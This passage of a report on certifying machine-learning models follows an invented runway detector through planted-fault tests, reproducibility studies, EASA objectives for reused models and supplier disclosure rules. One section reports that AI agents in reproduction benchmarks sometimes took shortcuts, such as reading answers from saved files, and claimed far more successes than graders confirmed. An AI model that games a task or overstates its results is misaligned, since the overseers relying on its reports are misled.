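Planted faults are the most practical way to estimate that detection rate. The runway team could train 20 detectors on pictures with a small white square in one corner of most runway scenes, check that erasing the square changes many of their answers, and mix them with 20 ordinary detectors. The requirement could look like this:

| Demand | Example for the runway detector (invented figures) |
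|---|---|
| State what the method explains | The score before its conversion to a probability, split into 64 regions, with positive and negative parts shown |
| Fix and record the settings | Software version, baseline, treatment of missing inputs, number of samples and seeds, where the method uses them |
| Show that the method depends on the weights | After randomisation, the six highest-scoring regions include on average at most one of the original six (chance would give 0.6) |
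| Find planted faults | The method flags at least 18 of the 20 faulty detectors and at most 2 of the 20 ordinary ones |
| Give steady answers | Repeated explanations of the same picture agree on the top region at least 95% of the time |
| Test the readers | Reviewers who don't know which detectors are faulty identify at least 16 of the 20 |
| Check every run | All ten final detectors meet the limit of 475 pictures in 500 |

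The first two rows draw on Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for reporting explanations, which also includes a method's known weaknesses. Some of the planted faults should be harder to see than a white square, such as a slight blur, because easy faults make a method look better than it is. If a method finds 18 of 20 planted faults, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 72% of faults of that kind.

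If the detector uses a shortcut in only one picture in 500, a random sample of 500 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The team should therefore draw pictures from each light and weather condition, and include the detector's mistakes as well as its correct reports.

A failed explanation check should count for more than a passed one. If only 410 of the 500 maps meet the limit, the team should have to find out why before the detector goes into an aircraft, even if the detector missed just 37 runways in the test. If 490 meet it, the detector still has to pass every other test, and the limit on misses stays at 44.

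## Whether a model can be rebuilt from its record

Suppose the runway team has left the company, and a new team has to use the record of run 7 alone to retrain the detector for a different camera. The only sure way to find out whether the record is good enough is to have strangers try to use it, but manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices hardly ever publish such trials. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning research, where a published paper serves as the record. A paper has much less detail than the record of run 7, so a certified project would probably do better than the figures from this research suggest.

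### Attempts by people

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports trying to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, allowing for small differences, and he succeeded with 162 (63.5%). One success took him four and a half years, on and off. He did better with papers that listed their hyperparameters, and he never reproduced one that needed a computer cluster.

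Raff emailed the authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Part of that gap may have other causes, and Raff suggests that a reply made him try harder, but the authors evidently knew details that their papers left out. Investigators working decades after a model was trained may be unable to ask its developers for such details.

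Raff made all the attempts himself, chose papers that interested him, and didn't record why each failure happened. From memory, he attributes the failures to ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients left for readers to work out, and unstated hyperparameters.

A complete record can also let anyone repeat a wrong result. *Leakage* means that a model had information in training that it won't have in use, for example because some test cases were also in the training set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. In every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, the advantage came from leakage. Reading the papers would not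 have exposed any of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if its data and code are available *and* the analysis is correct, a stricter definition than most.

### AI agents as rebuilders

Since 2024, researchers have also given this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and responds to the results. How well the agents do depends heavily on what they start with.

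AI agents have more or less mastered rerunning code that already works. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data, which the benchmark's makers have checked will run, and answers questions about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the corrected version of the benchmark, the best agent got all 39 tasks right and the runners-up scored 97.4%. Princeton HAL had already declared the original benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

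PaperBench is much harder, because the agent has to write all the code for 20 machine learning papers itself. A grader then marks thousands of small items, such as whether a particular loss function is correct. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on a subset of the papers, while people with machine learning doctorates or similar training scored 41% on the same subset. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report scores of 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for their own system, a team of specialised agents. These scores cover all 20 papers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human figure. Scores also varied hugely between papers, with Codex getting 57% on one and 1.5% on another. Newer models may well do better, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns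 against judging them by older models' scores.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released, which makes it the best test of how a missing item affects reproduction. For each paper, the study set in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on computing time. Four agents each tried once to reproduce each result.

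| What the rebuilder had | Source | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data already known to run | Nadgir and colleagues | 100% of 39 tasks |
| Code, data and trained weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 41% of 34 papers |
| Code and data, but no weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 27% of 33 papers |
| The paper and public data, but no code | Salunkhe and colleagues | 15% of 33 papers |
| The paper, years of time and sometimes the authors' help | Raff | 63.5% of 255 papers |

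Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the percentages in the middle rows would probably be higher with stronger agents. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time budget on average, so computing time wasn't the obstacle.

### What was missing

Missing code was the biggest obstacle. Across all four of Salunkhe and colleagues' agents, 10% of attempts succeeded without code and 22% with it. The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, mostly when there was no code to run.

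Published code is often incomplete, too. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used a language model to compare 100 papers with their code. Eighty-seven papers had code, but only 8 had code that the audit could find for every result it traced. Most of the 609 discrepancies were missing code or code that did something other than what the paper described. The audit seems reliable, since researchers who checked 120 findings judged only 1.7% wrong.

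A company called SAI found similar gaps when its software tried to rerun the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML 2026 conference. Of the 105 papers it could test in full, it confirmed more than 80% of the claims for only 8, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Another Chinese press report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the base as 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The problems included missing files, broken software dependencies and results that didn't match. One paper's selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the figure for the released version was 6.31%. Four papers relied on models that their suppliers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

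These studies count failures differently, so any ranking of causes is rough. Missing or incomplete code ranks first, followed by code that doesn't match its description, then unstated settings and software that no longer installs. Random seeds appear only as a possible cause. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance, and the researchers can't tell whether the agent, the seed or the hardware was the cause.

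This suggests a test that a regulator could require before certifying the runway detector. An engineer from outside the company trains ten detectors from the specification and the record, without access to the team. All ten must meet the limits on misses. At 2 hours and 35 minutes per run, the training takes about 26 hours on one processor. If the engineer has to ask a question, the team adds its answer to the record, because each question shows a gap in the record like those Raff's emails filled.

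An agent could do much of this work, though somebody has to check it. In Nadgir and colleagues' small experiment, people working with an agent reproduced results in about half the time. But in 20 of the original CORE-Bench tasks, an agent could get the answer without doing the work, for instance by reading it from a saved file. One of Salunkhe and colleagues' agents reported 43 successes, of which graders confirmed 10. Agents can also wrongly report failure. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a public challenge covering 2,226 papers, in which teams using agents fully reproduced 266 and reached conflicting results on 242. Some of the errors the teams reported turned out not to be errors.

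### Models built on someone else's training run

So far the runway team has trained its detector from random weights. Many companies would instead take a large network that a supplier has already trained on millions of pictures and fine-tune it on their own task. The record of the first, much longer training run then belongs to the supplier.

EASA's *Concept Paper* has three objectives for reused models:

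- Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the effects of reusing the model before building it in. The assessment covers whether the old and new tasks, operating conditions and performance requirements match, whether there is adequate technical documentation, and whether the licence restricts its use.
- Under RU-02, the applicant analyses what a bought-in model does, to confirm that it suits the requirements and the design.
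- Under RU-03, the applicant identifies functions of the model that it won't use and prepares to deactivate them.

If the applicant buys a finished model and uses it unchanged, LM-02 does not apply, so the applicant doesn't have to specify the eleven entries on the training list. That is reasonable, since the training has already happened. The applicant uses the supplier's documentation to meet LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, which include the evidence on bias, variance and the stability of the learning algorithm. If the documentation isn't good enough, those objectives apply to the applicant in full.

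But the applicant may be unable to meet them, because it can't retrain the supplier's network on resampled data without having the original data. It then has to persuade the supplier to produce the evidence, choose another model or convince EASA to accept an alternative. The applicant can still test the model thoroughly, and EASA expects it to assemble its own test set.

When a model is fine-tuned, all the learning objectives, LM-01 to LM-15, apply again, while RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the original network. EASA doesn't specify whether LM-02 then also covers the supplier's training or only the applicant's. If it covers only the applicant's, the specification can be complete for the fine-tuning without describing any of the earlier training.

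Suppose the runway team buys a network with 86 million weights, keeps 80 million of them fixed and retrains the other 6 million on its 28,000 pictures. (These figures are invented.) The team can hash the supplier's file and repeat its own fine-tuning exactly. Several things remain unknown:

The team can't check whether its test is independent of the training data. The supplier may have collected its training pictures from the web, where pilots post videos of landings. If some of those pictures show the same approaches as the team's test flights, the detector's score could be too high.

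*How much the supplier's run mattered.* The team's ten seeds change only the fine-tuning. Suppose the ten miss rates average 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. The tolerance calculation for ten runs then gives an upper limit of 1.23%, below the 1.5% allowed. But if the supplier had trained its network several times, the differences between those networks might have added a standard deviation of 0.18 points. The combined standard deviation would be √(0.08² + 0.18²), or about 0.20 points, which would raise the upper limit to roughly 1.57%, above what is allowed. This extra variation doesn't affect the team while it keeps the same network file, but it matters if the supplier withdraws that network and offers a successor, because the successor's miss rate could differ by the larger amount.

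RU-03 suits conventional software, where an engineer can disable an unused function. A network trained to recognise thousands of objects has no separate part for each. The team can remove the outputs it doesn't need, but the fixed weights will still respond to everything the network learned to recognise, including things that may look like a runway.

An investigator trying to find out whether wrong labels caused a model to miss runways may be unable to trace the problem back further than the supplier's file.

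### What suppliers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to prepare the information listed in Annex XI for any new model they put on the EU market. This information covers the architecture, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and cleaning of the data, the number of data points, and the computing power and energy used. The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, turns these requirements into a questionnaire, where a supplier can describe the whole training process in a few hundred words. Neither Annex XI nor the form covers random seeds or the order of the training data.

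The bigger problem for the runway team is that this information goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, when they request it. Companies that build on the model get less information under Annex XII, which covers the type and origin of the training data but not the training process. They could not use that information to claim the credit EASA allows for evidence on variance or stability.

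Two exceptions widen the gap. Suppliers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both sets of documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Yet these are the models an aircraft maker can most easily install and test on board. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, pictures or video, so a network that only recognises objects in pictures would usually fall outside the duties.

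Voluntary disclosure has become patchier. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 questions about how they build and release their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct its training data.

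A high score on the index doesn't make a model safe. The index measures only what companies publish, which may be less than they would show a customer under contract. But a manufacturer that relies on public documents for its EASA credit will find little to use.

### Training runs documented in public

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has released its OLMo language models with the training data, code, logs and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. For some of these models, outsiders can look up the exact text used at a given training step. Researchers on Marin, a project led from Stanford, go further. They describe each experiment in an open forum before running it, and they keep failed experiments public. Publishing failures is unusual, since Albertoni and colleagues list reluctance to report them among the reasons published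 records contain so little.

Marin's diary of a model with 32 billion weights records that the loss kept jumping during training and that several fixes didn't last. The team eventually changed the architecture partway through and continued from the existing weights. It later found that its shuffling method mixed the data poorly, and switched to another. Someone who had only the final architecture and settings would train a different model from the one the team released, and wouldn't know why the team had changed the architecture.

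Outsiders have used these records to train models. The chip maker AMD trained its own version of the smallest OLMo model on its own processors, using the published code and part of the published data. It deliberately changed parts of the original training and got broadly similar scores. The fifty runs of *PolyPythias*, which showed how much language models vary with the seed, were possible because the research group EleutherAI had published the recipe for its Pythia models.

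The checkpoints have also helped explain a model's behaviour. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training. After fine-tuning, a version trained on 3 trillion word fragments did more than 2% worse on several tests than one trained on 2.3 trillion. Longer training had made the network more sensitive to later changes. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a bought-in network would want to know this but couldn't find it out from the final weights alone.

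The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows that the text was in the data but not that it caused the answer. An investigator with only the weights could not do even this limited check.

These examples are language models, and nobody has certified one for an aircraft based on its public record. But they show that a very large training run can be documented in detail, so a customer has reason to doubt a supplier who says its own run was too complicated to record.

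### Disclosure without publication

Suppliers have better arguments than complexity for keeping their training recipes secret. A recipe can cost many millions to develop, and a competitor that reads it gets it for nothing. This is the usual reason suppliers withhold the details, and presumably why the car industry engineer's supplier wouldn't explain its model.

The manufacturer of the stroke program can't publish its patients' brain scans, and if patients can have their scans deleted, it may not be able to keep them all. Once a scan is deleted, no one can repeat the original training run, however good the record. The manufacturer can still keep the hashes and the frozen model, and retrain without the deleted scans to show that the results stay within tolerance.

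Some developers also fear misuse. Raff mentions that OpenAI withheld information and data about its language model GPT-2 for security reasons while others were trying to reproduce it. Someone with the runway detector's weights could work out a pattern that, when laid beside a runway, makes the detector miss the runway. This is a good reason to keep the weights from the public, but not from a certifier.

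None of these objections rules out showing the record to a few people under strict conditions. Under US medical device regulation, a supplier can send confidential details to the FDA in a *master file*, which the device maker refers to in its own application without reading it. Aviation regulators could treat the training record of a bought-in network the same way, which would let them check the evidence on variance and stability while the supplier keeps its secrets. But the manufacturer, which answers for the aircraft, still wouldn't know what is in the file and would have to rely on the regulator's staff to understand it.

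*Escrow* is a way to keep a model rebuildable over the long life of an aircraft. The supplier deposits its data, code and checkpoints with a third party, which releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt, stops supporting the model or has to answer questions after an accident. Companies have long used escrow for ordinary software. Experience with published code suggests that an untested deposit will often be missing a file, so the contract should provide for a trial rebuild before the third party seals the deposit.

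The supplier can also let an assessor rerun a sample of the training on the supplier's premises, so the data stays there. The assessor then has to make sure the supplier's computers perform the calculations they appear to perform.

A replay confirms that the record is accurate, but the runway team also needs to know whether its test flights were in the supplier's data. The assessor can check this on the same visit by searching the supplier's pictures for near-copies of the 8,000 test pictures. The team has to hand over its test set for this search, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping a copy.
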